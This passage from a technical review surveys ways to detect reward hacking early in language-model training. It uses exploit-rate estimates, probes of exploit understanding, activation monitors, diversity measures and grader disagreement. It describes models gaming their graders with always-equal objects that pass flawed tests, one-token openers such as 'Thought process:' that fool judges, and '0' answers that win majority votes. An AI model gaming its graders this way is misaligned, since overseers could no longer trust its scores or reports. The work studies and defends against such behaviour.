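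Even so, the early estimates were much too low:

| Checkpoint | Estimated exploits per million attempts | Exploits per million in ordinary sampling | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.003 | 290 | about 100,000 times too low |
| 6 | 50 | 3,000 | 60 times too low |
| 15 | 0.05 | 4,500 | 90,000 times too low |
| 25 | 310 | 11,000 | 35 times too low |
| 44 | 12,000 | 66,000 | 5.5 times too low |
| 76 | 1,400,000 | 350,000 | 4 times too high |
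| 100 | 1,100,000 | 440,000 | 2.5 times too high |
| 228 | 1,100,000 | 610,000 | 1.8 times too high |

Between checkpoints 6 and 15, the estimate fell by a factor of 1,000 while the measured rate rose by half. The early estimates typically depended on one to ten successful exploits, so a single unusual opening could change them greatly. By the time the estimates were accurate to within a factor of ten, exploits made up 6.6% of ordinary attempts and could have been found by sampling. A low estimate is therefore not evidence that a run is safe.

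For four of the more complicated exploit types, ordinary sampling found nothing before checkpoint 25. At that checkpoint, the estimated rate was 810 per million, quite close to the measured 990. Nobody can check the earlier estimates for these types, because finding no exploits in about 4,000 attempts only shows that the rate was probably below 760 per million. The earlier estimates were also only slightly lower than those for exploits that had already appeared, so they gave little indication of which exploits would appear first.

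### Covering more of the routes to an exploit

Other researchers have had more success with different proposals. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* describes adding a vector to a model's activations to make harmful answers more likely. To stay close to the original model, the method can blend the modified model's predictions with the original's for each word, or switch back to the original after the first part of the answer. Its estimates matched those from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

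The task was probably easier than EleutherAI's. The models answered without reasoning first, and in the main tests, weakening their general tendency to refuse was enough to produce harmful answers. But an exploit can follow from many unrelated lines of reasoning. The comparison also left out prompts for which 10,000 ordinary samples included no harmful answer, so it provides no evidence about even rarer events.

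A method that needs no proposal might miss fewer routes. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) have the original model write many answers in parallel and pause at intervals. At each pause, they group the unfinished answers by the model's internal activations. They copy answers in sparse groups and drop some in crowded ones, adjusting the answers' weights so that each group keeps its total probability. This directs more of the sampling to unusual answers without altering the model.

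The method modestly reduced the number of samples needed. On a story prompt that led a very small model to write something toxic about 12 times per million attempts, the best version did as well as ordinary sampling with 2.2 times as many samples. Grouping answers by their current toxicity score alone made the method do worse than ordinary sampling.

The new method had a bigger advantage when Liu and colleagues widened the definition of "toxic" after generating the samples. With the widest definition, the error of the method that alters activations rose from 3% to 58%, because its samples had targeted the old definition. Versions of the new method that used activations for grouping stayed within 3% of the reference rate. A team that probes for one form of an exploit and later discovers another would face the same problem, though Liu and colleagues tested toxic stories and harmful requests,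 not exploits of a grader.

### A trend from the first few checkpoints

EleutherAI got better results by ignoring the size of the estimates and looking only at their trend. For each exploit type, the team fitted a line to the estimates from the first two or three checkpoints and used its slope to predict whether the exploit would ever exceed 10% of attempts. Six of the 16 cases passed that threshold. With three checkpoints, all six had steeper slopes than the other ten. With two, a case that passed had a steeper slope than one that didn't in 90% of the possible pairs. Openings written by Claude did no better than chance.

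The three-checkpoint forecast used data up to about step 14, when the model exploited in less than 0.5% of attempts. The model's average exploit rate first passed 10% between checkpoints 44 and 76, so the lead time was at least 30 steps on average.

However, EleutherAI warns that the test was too easy. Eight of the ten negative cases came from control models that had not trained on exploits, so a method could do well just by telling an exploit-trained model from the others. The other two came from the exploit-trained model, too few to show that the method can predict which exploits will emerge within a run. The training and test exploits also resembled each other in style and format, while the control data looked quite different. In a real run, the model might find an exploit that nobody had built a probe for.

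For some exploits, counting them in sampled attempts might have worked as well as the probe. The measured average rate rose from 290 to 4,500 per million over the same three checkpoints, and even the starting rate should be visible in the roughly 10,000 attempts the team sampled at the first checkpoint. The probe would help most with exploit types that had not yet appeared in any sample.

### Questions about a ready-made exploit

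Instead of trying to make the model exploit, a team can test whether the model understands how an exploit works. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained a 14-billion-parameter coding model with GRPO against an incomplete test suite with three known flaws. One flaw let a program pass by returning an object that compares as equal to any value. During training, they repeatedly showed the model the same finished programs, which passed the incomplete tests but failed the complete ones. They asked about three components of what they call proxy reward internalization:

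- Correctness self-assessment: does this program solve the task?
- Proxy recognition: would a limited test suite accept it, and what might the suite miss?
- Exploit reasoning: is there a specific way in which it could pass the tests despite failing the task?

Two other language models scored each answer from 0 to 5. The combined score is the share of exploits for which all three answers got at least 4.

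The components reached the team's threshold of 0.35 in the order above, at about steps 27, 47 and 103. The combined score passed it near step 124, about 40 steps before onset at step 164. The team defined onset as exploits making up at least 25% of the model's own answers in two consecutive evaluations. It chose the 0.35 threshold to describe the results, but says nearby thresholds give the same order.

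To see whether the score adds anything to the current exploit rate, Beigi and colleagues sorted 200 checkpoints from before onset by both measures and looked at the exploit rate 20 steps later:

| Exploit rate now | Rate 20 steps later, low score | Middle score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 5% | 18% | 37% |
| 5–15% | 12% | 31% | 56% |
| 15–30% | 25% | 48% | 63% |

A model that showed little sign of the exploit but had a high score later exploited more often than a model that had a low score but was already exploiting in 15–30% of its answers. Training progress could explain part of this difference, since later checkpoints tend to have higher scores and be closer to onset.

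The 40-step lead is also measured against a late onset. The study classes a model that exploits in 4% of answers as quiet, but a team reading 75 of its answers would have a 95% chance of finding at least one exploit. To show that the questions warn earlier than counting does, the study would have to compare them with the first step at which counting could detect the rise.

The questions measure whether a model can explain an exploit, which is different from whether it will use one. Llama 3 8B Instruct scored higher than the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model (0.82 compared with 0.78) but exploited less (48% compared with 65%). In an earlier experiment, EleutherAI fine-tuned Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS-20b on some exploits and tested them on others. Both found about 35% of the new exploits when told to look for them. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS-20b exploited in about 25% of cases and Qwen 3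 32B in less than 5%. An alarm threshold set on one model may therefore be wrong for another.

### Signals in the activations

Beigi and colleagues also looked for the three components inside the model. They recorded its activations just before it answered each question, then subtracted the average for low-scoring answers from the average for high-scoring ones. The difference gave a direction for each component, and they measured how far the activations pointed in that direction at each checkpoint. The signals appeared at about steps 22, 43 and 96, between four and seven steps before the corresponding signals in the answers. When the team removed all three directions during generation, the exploit rate fell by 26 percentage points while accuracy on ordinary coding hardly changed, which suggests that the directions play some part in exploitation.

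But the team calculated these directions from the model at step 200, after exploits had become common, so someone monitoring a first run could not have used them at step 22.

*From Rebound to Remedy* describes a direction that a team can calculate before training, using 60 pairs of everyday sentences that differ in whether someone takes an illegitimate shortcut. In coding runs, exploits scored higher on this direction than other answers in about 97% of comparisons, whereas unrelated directions such as verbosity were close to chance. Training barely changed the direction. However, the average score rose along with the exploit rate, not clearly ahead of it, so it seems to track the exploit's spread rather than predict it.

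Another approach is to train a model to exploit on purpose, then train a classifier on its activations. In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) fine-tuned one copy of a model on ordinary instructions and another entirely on exploits, and trained a classifier to tell their activations apart. They tested it on copies trained on mixtures of the two kinds of data. When only 5% of the mixture was exploits, the classifier's F1 score, which combines misses and false alarms on a scale from 0 to 1, ranged from 0.76 to 0.91 across three model families. GPT-4o provided the reference labels by judging the models' answers.

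A team could build such a detector before an exploit spreads, as long as it has examples. But Wilhelm and colleagues compared finished models rather than following one through training, so they did not measure lead time. They also found that the signal was strongest early in the reasoning for Llama and late for Qwen, so a detector that reads only the first part of the reasoning could work well on Llama and badly on Qwen.

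### Exploits return quickly after suppression

After a team trains an exploit away, the model may relearn it much faster than it did the first time. At about step 180, when exploits made up about 40% of answers, Beigi and colleagues began using the complete test suite to reward the model. The exploit rate dropped to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3%. After 80 steps, they restored the flawed tests. The exploit rate returned to 25% after 22 steps, compared with 164 steps in the original run.

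The combined score stayed near 0.73 throughout the repair. Beigi and colleagues conclude that the better reward stopped the model from using the exploit but did not remove its understanding of the exploit. When they replaced the reward with random numbers instead, the score fell back towards 0.15, its level in an honest model.

Comparing 22 steps with 164 exaggerates the effect, because the original run had to discover the exploits first, while the second run started with a rate of 3%. It would be fairer to compare the 22 steps with the number the original run took to get from 3% to 25%. In a best-of-64 loop, an exploit could return quickly without any hidden understanding, since one that appears in 3% of samples and always wins would make up 86% of the next selected set.

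Because the score stayed constant, an alarm with a threshold of 0.35 would have continued throughout the repair, although exploits had almost disappeared and the reward no longer favoured them. A model that is good at reviewing code should be able to explain why a bad program passes weak tests, so a high score is a reason for concern only if the grader has a flaw to exploit.

Restricting the score to a single exploit could be useful after a partial repair. Beigi and colleagues fixed two of the three flaws and continued training. Within 60 steps, the share of answers exploiting the remaining flaw rose to between 49% and 61%, depending on which flaw it was. The model's ability to explain that exploit began rising 12 to 17 steps before its use of the exploit did.

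### Are the first exploits accidents?

The two main studies seem to disagree about how exploitation begins. Most of the early exploits in EleutherAI's study looked accidental, with no words like "cheat" or "bypass" in the reasoning. When such words appeared in exploits at checkpoint 15, the first one typically came about three-quarters of the way through. In Beigi and colleagues' experiment, the model could explain exploits dozens of steps before it used them regularly.

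Much of the disagreement may come from measuring different stages of training. At checkpoint 15, EleutherAI's model exploited in 0.45% of attempts. By checkpoint 44, the rate was 6.6%, and most exploits contained such words. Beigi and colleagues put onset at 25%, and by that point deliberate reasoning could have become common in EleutherAI's model too. Both results would then fit the same sequence, in which a model first produces an exploit by chance, training reinforces it, and the model later starts reasoning about it.

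The studies also measured different things. EleutherAI examined what the model wrote leading up to an exploit, while Beigi and colleagues asked leading questions about an exploit they had supplied. A model might answer those questions well and still produce its own first exploits by accident. It could also score high on correctness self-assessment while being wrong, because the judges rewarded a clear and well-supported opinion. At step 40, after this score had passed its threshold, the model still treated 82% of the exploits it was shown as correct solutions in its reasoning. By step 200, that figure had fallen to 14%, and the model acknowledged that the program was wrong in 74% of cases.

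EleutherAI's search for particular words may overstate the number of accidents. In an example from step 40 of the other study, the model planned to write a class whose equality check always returns true so that its output would match the target. It described the exploit exactly but seemed to regard it as a valid solution. A search for "cheat" or "bypass" would have missed this plan.

Some exploits may also need too little reasoning to leave a trace. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) describes maths problems with a hint that gives away the answer. A monitor that read the model's reasoning caught the model using hints that took several steps to decode, but failed when the hint was direct. This fits EleutherAI's observation that simpler exploits generally appeared first.

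To settle this, researchers would need to ask the direct questions and collect the first natural exploits in the same run. Judges could look in the model's reasoning for a description of the exploit's mechanism instead of particular words. Researchers could also remove that description and let the model continue, to see whether it still exploits.

A grader rewards an accidental exploit as readily as a deliberate one, so in a best-of-64 loop an accidental exploit could become dominant before the model begins to reason about it. A probe that measures only deliberate exploitation could miss this completely. EleutherAI's results suggest that the model's tendency to exploit deliberately may still be worth tracking, because its growth was predictive even while most exploits were accidental.

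### Probing between rounds

Both studies used known coding exploits, and neither trained a model in rounds on its own selected outputs. EleutherAI's supervised fine-tuning resembles the last step of a round, but its training data were exploits, whereas the outputs selected in early rounds would be mostly honest answers. Beigi and colleagues used GRPO, so their lead of 40 steps can't be converted to a fixed number of rounds.

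When an exploit spreads quickly, probing once per round would take too long to reveal a trend. A team could instead save and probe checkpoints during fine-tuning. EleutherAI's first three checkpoints came at steps 1, 5 and 14, with four examples per step, so the model had trained on only 56 examples by the third. In a round with 2,048 selected answers, a team would reach that point less than 3% of the way through fine-tuning. But if exploits made up 6.2% of the selected answers, the first 56 examples would include only three or four exploits, and the trend would probably take longer to appear.

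The team would also need to probe the model with the prompts and sampling settings planned for the next round. Deng and colleagues found that the timing of onset also depends on the training recipe, so even an exact estimate of propensity could not predict it alone.

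## Loss of diversity among outputs

A loss of diversity could reveal an exploit that nobody has identified, but diversity across all outputs barely changes while the exploit is rare. Healthy training also makes outputs less diverse, so near-identical answers to unrelated prompts should be a more specific sign, especially among the outputs selected for training. None of the studies below tested whether any measure of diversity gives a warning before onset.

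### What each measure captures

| Measure | How to calculate it | What lowers it |
|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | Take −Σ p log p over the model's possible next tokens (words or parts of words), then average over the text | The model becoming surer of each next word |
| Distinct phrases | Count the different sequences of one to five words in a set of outputs | Repeated wording |
| Embedding diversity | Convert each output to a vector that represents its meaning, then subtract the average similarity between pairs from 1 | Similar content, even in different words |
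| Distinct accepted solutions | Count the different solutions that pass, or the share of equations in them that are unique | Repeated methods |
| Success within k attempts (pass@k) | Find the share of problems with at least one correct answer among k | Losing the rarer routes to a correct answer |

*B-STaR* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) also uses a stricter form of the last measure, which counts a problem only if at least S of the k attempts are correct and distinct.

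Measured diversity depends on which outputs a team compares. If a model gives the same answer every time it gets a particular question, but different answers to different questions, its outputs have high diversity across prompts and none within a single prompt.

Success within k attempts also depends on which grader marks the answers. If honest attempts succeed 10% of the time, a gold check finds at least one correct answer in 32 attempts on 96.6% of problems. That figure falls only to 95.7% when an exploit replaces 6.2% of all attempts. With the training grader, success would rise instead. On problems the model can't solve, an exploit that appears in 1% of attempts and always passes would raise success within 32 attempts from zero to 28%. Sudden progress on the hardest prompts is therefore worth checking for an exploit.

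### Total entropy falls late

Suppose a model's honest answers to a prompt carry 20 bits of entropy, as if it were choosing among about a million equally likely texts. The exploit is always the same text, so it carries none. If the exploit's share of answers is s, the total entropy in bits is

H = 20(1 − s) − s log₂ s − (1 − s) log₂(1 − s).

The first term comes from the variety of honest answers, and the other two come from uncertainty about whether the next answer will be honest.

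| Exploit's share | Total entropy | Fall from the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20.0 bits | |
| 1% | 19.9 bits | 0.6% |
| 6.2% | 19.1 bits | 4.5% |
| 40% | 13.0 bits | 35% |
| 98.3% | 0.5 bits | 98% |

In the best-of-64 example, entropy would fall by 4.5% after the first round and almost to zero after the second. A team could easily mistake the first drop for ordinary learning.

Entropy averaged over all tokens can stay nearly flat even while the exploit takes over. Suppose each honest answer has 200 tokens, at 0.1 bits per token, and the exploit is a single token, such as the lone brace that fooled Lyu and colleagues' judges. When exploits make up half of all answers, total entropy has fallen from 20 to 11 bits per answer, but the average length has fallen to about 100 tokens, so entropy per token has risen slightly, to 0.11 bits. It is still about 0.11 bits when exploits make up 98.3% of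 answers.

Entropy over final answers can also rise. If the final answers of honest attempts at a problem have only 2 bits of entropy, a new wrong answer raises the entropy until it makes up 20% of attempts. An alarm triggered only by falling entropy would miss an exploit at this stage. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) provides some evidence of such a rise in real training, reporting that rare or little-explored solutions coincided with higher entropy during reinforcement learning.

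### Near-identical answers to unrelated prompts

Similarity should increase in the selected set before it increases in the raw samples. In the best-of-64 example, exploits already make up 6.2% of the first selected set while their raw rate is still 0.1%. The set contains one answer per prompt, so similarity has to be measured across prompts. This is an advantage because honest answers to unrelated questions shouldn't resemble each other as much as honest answers to the same question do.

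The exploit would still be hard to see in the average similarity between answers. Of the 2,048 selected answers, 127 would be exploits, but only 0.4% of all pairs would consist of two exploits. If those pairs were identical texts, with a similarity of 1, and all other pairs averaged 0.2, the overall average would be only 0.203.

Counting near-identical pairs works much better. The selected set would contain about 8,000 such pairs, compared with about two among 2,048 randomly chosen raw answers. The method needs at least two copies of an exploit, so in the earlier case where an exploit appears only once in 65,536 answers, the first selected set contains no such pair. The second contains about 32 copies, or roughly 500 pairs, one round before exploits make up 39% of the set.

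Harmless templates would also produce matches, since refusals and very short answers can be identical across prompts. Comparing the scores of responses to the same prompt with and without the template, as OpenAI did for its goblins, would show whether the grader scores the template higher.

*Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) offers some support for examining the top-scoring answers before training. In on-policy distillation, a teacher model scores a student model's outputs, and the student learns from those scores. The study sorted the student's initial answers into ten equal groups by the teacher's score and compared the groups' correctness, length and rate of severe repetition. In one setup, pathological answers were rare overall but received high scores, and training made them more common. The study measured repetition within individual answers, so it doesn't show whether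 different answers were becoming alike.

Another approach is to measure how much the model's outputs depend on the prompt. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a drop in the size of activations in the model's final layer, which indicates that the model is producing a high-scoring template regardless of the prompt. This measure needs no extra model and little computing time. But according to the survey, the drop happens as the exploit takes hold rather than beforehand.

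### Successful training narrows outputs too

Two studies of iterative self-training show that a general loss of diversity would often be a false alarm. Diversity fell in both, even though answers were selected by comparing them with known correct ones, which left little room for exploits.

Wu, Li and Liu (2024), in *Progress or Regress?*, tested three recipes on the open model Mistral-7B. One fine-tuned it on its own correct answers, another trained it to prefer its correct answers to its wrong ones, and the third alternated between the two. After each round, they sampled 50 answers per problem. The answers became less diverse over the rounds under every recipe, as measured by distinct phrases, embeddings and distinct equations, among both correct and incorrect answers. Accuracy rose meanwhile. On a set of school maths problems, it went from 61.8% after initial supervised training to a best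 of 68.9% with the first recipe and 72.8% with the third.

They also showed why the two trends go together. When they gave the first model up to 64 attempts at each problem it had failed but later models had solved, it solved nearly all of them. Training had therefore mostly made the model more likely to give correct answers it could already produce, and giving those answers more reliably means producing fewer alternatives.

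Zeng and colleagues followed the same base model through nine rounds on harder maths problems, sampling 32 answers per problem. When they selected answers only by the final result, the share of distinct equations fell sharply, although accuracy improved. The share of problems with several different correct solutions rose at first and then declined. Diversity held up when they added a second grader, a model that scores each step of the reasoning.

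The combined grader is arguably easier to exploit than a comparison with the correct answer, since it includes a trained model, which can have flaws that the comparison doesn't. Yet in this experiment, diversity held up under the combined grader and fell when outputs were selected by the comparison alone. Verma describes a similar effect in reinforcement learning, where training on a single accuracy score collapsed but training on several scores for different qualities did not. A narrow reward can therefore reduce diversity even when nothing is exploiting it.

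Online reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers has the same problem. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) describes rapid falls in entropy as common in such training, and *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) notes that the rate of success within k attempts falls as training continues. Loss of diversity can do harm even without an exploit. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that the models whose entropy fell furthest were the worst calibrated.

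*Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) rewarded a model for lower entropy, and the model's reasoning improved. In such a run, entropy is the reward with its sign reversed, so it can't serve as a separate warning.

*Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that entropy falls more on problems the model was rewarded for in training than on others. This difference might help separate honest learning from an exploit. Honest learning should leave answers to new prompts more varied than answers to trained ones, while an exploit that works on every prompt should make both equally uniform. The paper used the difference to identify which problems a model had trained on, and did not test it on exploits.

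### Majority votes and the same answer to everything

Some self-training methods have no reference answers, so they grade the model's answers by majority vote. The model answers each problem many times, and every answer that matches the most common one earns the reward. A model can exploit this by answering "0" to every question, because its answers then always match.

*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* followed this process in online reinforcement learning. A 7-billion-parameter maths model trained on 17,398 problems, making 32 attempts at each. At first, its accuracy on separate tests rose about as fast as that of a control model trained with the correct answers. The self-trained model's accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while the control kept improving. The self-assigned reward jumped only as accuracy fell, so it gave no early warning.

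The collapsed model answered every question with nearly random text followed by the same final answer. This text made its token entropy very high, so an alarm for low entropy would not have gone off. The study did not track the diversity of outputs before the collapse, so it's unclear whether the final answers had already begun to converge.

In a second experiment, the model trained on just 30 competition problems. It settled on a single answer to nearly every problem, but accuracy remained high, so loss of diversity within each problem would have been a false alarm. Some such loss is unavoidable, since *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that a majority-vote reward pushes the probability of the model's most likely answer towards 1, whether that answer is right or wrong.

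*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an example of an exploit in which the text stayed varied and coherent. At step 846 of a majority-vote run on science questions, a 3-billion-parameter model correctly calculated the 68.4 grams of sugar needed in one problem and derived the right formula for a wheel's maximum speed in another. It then gave 0 as the final answer to both. Measures of distinct phrases or embedding diversity could easily have missed this, but a count of final answers across problems would have revealed it.

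Hard problems make this kind of exploit more likely to win the vote. If honest attempts at a problem all give different answers, a stock answer needs only two of 32 votes to win. A stock answer that appears in 5% of attempts will then win 48% of the time. If 40% of attempts reach the same correct answer, the stock answer will almost never win. Consistent with this, *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* also found that training on only the easiest third of the problems considerably delayed the collapse.

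### One problem's answers and all problems' answers

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) tested majority voting and other rewards that a model derives from its own outputs. With every reward, performance rose and later fell, and the timing depended mainly on the starting model. The number of training problems also mattered. Training was stable with 128 problems or fewer, but sets of 512 or more consistently led to exploitation.

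Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, explains the loss of diversity as a race between two processes. Majority voting makes the model more certain of its current answer to each problem. At the same time, every problem reinforces any slight preference for one answer across all problems, because the problems share the model's weights. If the model becomes certain of its individual answers first, they resist the shared preference. Adding problems slows the first process, since each problem gets a smaller part of the training, but doesn't slow the second.

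In Ding's simplified model, collapse becomes likely above about

N = 2.6/(λ²G)

problems, where λ is the strength of the connection between problems and G is larger when the model starts out less certain. With λ = 0.1 and initial answers that are 62% certain, G is 0.51 and the formula gives roughly 500 problems. The simulated threshold was 536. In runs that collapsed, the majority-vote reward reached 0.999 while accuracy fell from 80% to 50%, no better than chance.

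This suggests comparing two kinds of entropy, one for the answers to a single problem and one for all answers pooled together. With two possible answers, each correct for half of the problems, training can end in three ways:

| Outcome | Entropy within each problem | Entropy of pooled answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each problem keeps its own preferred answer | 0 bits | 1 bit | Near its starting level |
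| The model gives one answer to everything | 0 bits | 0 bits | Chance |
| The model follows an arbitrary rule that uses both answers equally | 0 bits | 1 bit | Chance |

Entropy among answers to the same problem falls to zero whether training succeeds or fails, so it can't distinguish the two. Entropy pooled across problems detects when a model gives one answer to everything, but it misses when the answers vary in a pattern unrelated to the task. The latter happened when Ding trained a small transformer with an added reward for keeping the pooled answers balanced, which prevented the model from giving one answer to everything.

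Pooled entropy might give an early warning of the second outcome. Among simulated runs with identical settings near the threshold, chance decided which ones collapsed, within about the first 100 of 300 passes through the data. But Ding does not test pooled entropy as an alarm, and defines collapse by a closely related measure, the imbalance between the two answers. Predictions made before training were also unreliable in the transformer. In one version, 17 of 42 runs collapsed, although its confidence in its answers had seemed too high for that to happen. Ding did not test pretrained language models, and *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) still describes when training without labels works as unsettled.

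A loop that trains in rounds may be somewhat safer, because the votes don't change while the model trains on them. When *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* took its majority answers from the original model throughout, training remained stable and accuracy was similar to what the online method had before it collapsed. A round-based loop falls between these two cases because it repeats the vote with a new model each round. An answer that becomes slightly too common in one round can still win more votes in the next.

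### Short openers and a favourite idea

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu et al., 2025) reports a clearer case of collapse onto a template. During reinforcement learning, a model's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. It had learned to reply with openers such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", which the judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, accepted as correct. In a later test on 6,000 general questions, this judge accepted "Thought process:" 67% of the time.

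Another run that didn't collapse showed no such drop in length. A test of diversity needs the same kind of comparison, but Zhao and colleagues reported only length and distance from the original model, both of which changed sharply during the collapse. They did not measure similarity among the highest-scoring answers, which might have risen earlier, while most answers were still long.

A model can also narrow its ideas while varying its wording. *REI* (2026) studies models that suggest the next improvement to a code repository. In one example, the best change was to the optimizer, the part of the code that updates a model's weights. Before reinforcement learning, the model's suggestions missed this change but covered several other kinds. After training with each of three reinforcement learning methods, all eight suggestions concerned attention, a different component. According to *REI*, repeating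 one category was the easiest way to satisfy the reward model or match the training data, and short-term scores stayed level or rose.

To detect this, a team would have to count categories of ideas as well as phrases. The example compares models before and after training, so it doesn't show whether variety fell before the scores became misleading.

### Exploits that keep outputs varied

Some exploits, like those that earned a bonus in the experiments of Wang and colleagues, add a small recurring feature to otherwise normal answers. If an exploit adds the same ten words to every 300-word answer, about 97% of the text can remain as varied as before. Similarity between whole answers would therefore barely change, even though every answer contained those words.

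Coding exploits can also be hard to spot because programs that return stored answers to the visible tests contain different values for each task, so they may have few phrases in common. An embedding might also group programs by their intended task, when the relevant similarity is how they pass the tests.

Teams can partly solve this by comparing smaller pieces of each output, such as openings, closing sentences, final answers and any code that refers to the tests. In the science example, comparing only the final answers would have been enough. But to choose which piece to compare, teams need some idea of what the exploit might look like, which weakens the main advantage of measuring diversity over counting known exploits.

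### The missing comparison with healthy runs

The studies of iterative self-training tracked diversity carefully but had no known exploit. The experiments in which an exploit took over mostly described the outputs afterwards, without measuring how their diversity changed beforehand. Even a clear fall in diversity before the onset of an exploit would be weak evidence of a warning sign unless diversity fell less in comparable runs without an exploit.

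Wang and colleagues' existing runs could provide this comparison, since they include runs with onset, without onset, and with no bonus on offer. The detectors they compared were language models that read the training logs or the model's reasoning. They did not test a simple measure of diversity.

Researchers could set an alarm threshold on some of these runs and count misses and false alarms on the rest. They would also have to show that measuring diversity gives an earlier warning than counting the habit, because Wang and colleagues partly define onset by how common the habit is among the highest-scoring outputs. Whole-answer similarity would probably do poorly on habits this small, so the test should also measure phrases shared by answers to unrelated prompts.

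## Disagreement between graders

A second grader can flag an exploit that nobody has described, as long as it doesn't share the flaw that lets the exploit past the first grader. But any two graders also disagree about some honest answers, so a rare exploit barely changes the overall rate of disagreement. The exploit shows up far more clearly among the answers selected for training. Most experiments have instead compared graders on ordinary samples. They found that disagreement grows as training goes wrong, but did not establish that it gives warning beforehand.

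### Four measurements called disagreement

| What a team compares | What it needs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The training grader with a gold check | A trusted measure, usually an expensive one | Whatever the gold check gets wrong |
| The training grader with a stronger grader or a panel | One or more better models | Exploits that also fool the better models |
| Several similar graders with one another | Versions of the grader with small differences in training | Exploits of a flaw that all the versions have |
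| One grader's verdicts before and after an irrelevant change to the answer | A way to rewrite an answer without changing its content | Exploits that survive the rewriting |

Suppose a reward model gives high scores to medical answers with bullet points, regardless of their content. A doctor would mark down a bad answer in this style, and a stronger language model might too. Five reward models trained on the same human choices would probably all score it highly, so their scores would differ little. Rewriting the bullets as a paragraph would lower the score and reveal the flaw without a second grader.

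Developers already use simple versions of these checks. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a search for inconsistent grades on identical or very similar code changes. It also describes an extra judge that examines every submission that passes the tests and removes the reward from those it classifies as exploits. But a judge that affects the reward becomes part of the training grader. The model can learn to fool both the tests and the judge, so the developers need another grader for an independent comparison.

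### Disputes in raw and selected answers

Suppose the training grader and a second grader disagree on 6% of honest answers, and an exploit always passes the training grader but fails the second. If exploits make up 1% of answers, the graders disagree on 6.9% of all answers. To detect that rise four times out of five, a team would need to run both graders on about 8,500 answers from each round. But best-of-64 filtering would select the exploit on 47% of prompts, and the graders would disagree on about half of the selected answers.

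| Exploit's share of raw answers | Disagreement in raw answers | Disagreement in the selected set | Disagreement in the selected set if both graders accept the exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.0% | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| 0.1% | 6.1% | 11.8% | 5.6% |
| 1% | 6.9% | 50.6% | 3.2% |

In the last column, disagreement falls as the exploit spreads, because the graders sometimes disagree about honest answers but both accept the exploits that replace them. A team could easily mistake this for a sign that its grader was becoming more reliable.

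When exploits make up only 0.1% of raw answers, a team would need to check about 300 selected answers from each round to detect the rise in disagreement from 6% to 11.8%. Reading the disputed selected answers is much quicker. Just over half of them are exploits, so reading four gives a 95% chance of finding one. Without a second grader, the team would have to read 47 selected answers for the same chance. Among disputed raw answers, by contrast, fewer than 2% are exploits.

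Real selected sets would contain more disputes over honest answers than this, because selection favours any answer that the training grader overrates. For example, Rao and colleagues' experts rejected more than a quarter of the accepted maths answers they checked. If the graders disagreed on 30% of the honest selected answers, the team would have to read about 15 disputed ones.

This comparison is also affordable. With 2,048 prompts and 32 answers to each, the selected set contains one answer in 32. If a gold judge costs 20 times as much per answer as the training judge, as in Yang and colleagues' experiments, grading the whole selected set with it would cost about 60% as much as grading all the answers with the training judge.

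Yao and colleagues also used a judge that played no part in training to measure how often exploits occurred in just the outputs that the training reward scored higher than the starting model's. This shows whether the reward is favouring exploits, which an average over all outputs can hide.

The 6% in the example is realistic for narrow questions but low for broad ones. In one comparison of three leading models grading single rubric criteria, each agreed with the other two on 95% to 97% of them. Judging whether an agent has cheated is harder. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), two language models reviewed 420 runs of one type of machine-learning task for reward hacking. They agreed that 41 were hacks and disagreed about 57.

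### A weak grader against a panel

The most detailed study of grader disagreement during training is *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, by Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026). They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO on medical and science questions, using rubrics to score its answers. In each subject, one run used a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and another used a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 steps, a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the model's answers to 300 separate prompts, but the panel never influenced the training.

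To focus on what the model had just learned, they took the criteria that the training grader credited at each checkpoint but had not credited 25 steps earlier. They then calculated the share of these criteria, weighted by the rubric, that all three panel members rejected.

| Training grader | Subject | New credits that the panel rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Weak | Science | Rose from 63% to 75% |
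| Strong | Medicine | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Strong | Science | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weak grader on medical questions, the panel's score peaked at step 250, while the training score kept rising almost to the end of the run at step 475. A separate health benchmark peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the strong grader, the training and panel scores stayed close. Models with 14 and 32 billion parameters reached higher panel scores, but the share of rejected new credits still rose by about 25 points under the weak grader.

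The level of this measure is hard to interpret because random errors are over-represented among new credits. A criterion that the answer never meets counts as a new credit whenever the grader passes it after failing it last time. Before training, the weak grader wrongly credited only about 10% of medical criteria, yet the panel rejected 39% of the first new credits.

The share of new credits that are wrong can rise even if the exploit hasn't spread. If a checkpoint brings 40 wrong new credits and 60 correct ones, the wrong share is 40%. If legitimate learning then slows, and a later checkpoint brings the same 40 wrong credits but only 20 correct ones, the share rises to 67%. The better evidence of exploitation in these runs is that the training score kept rising after the panel's score had levelled off.

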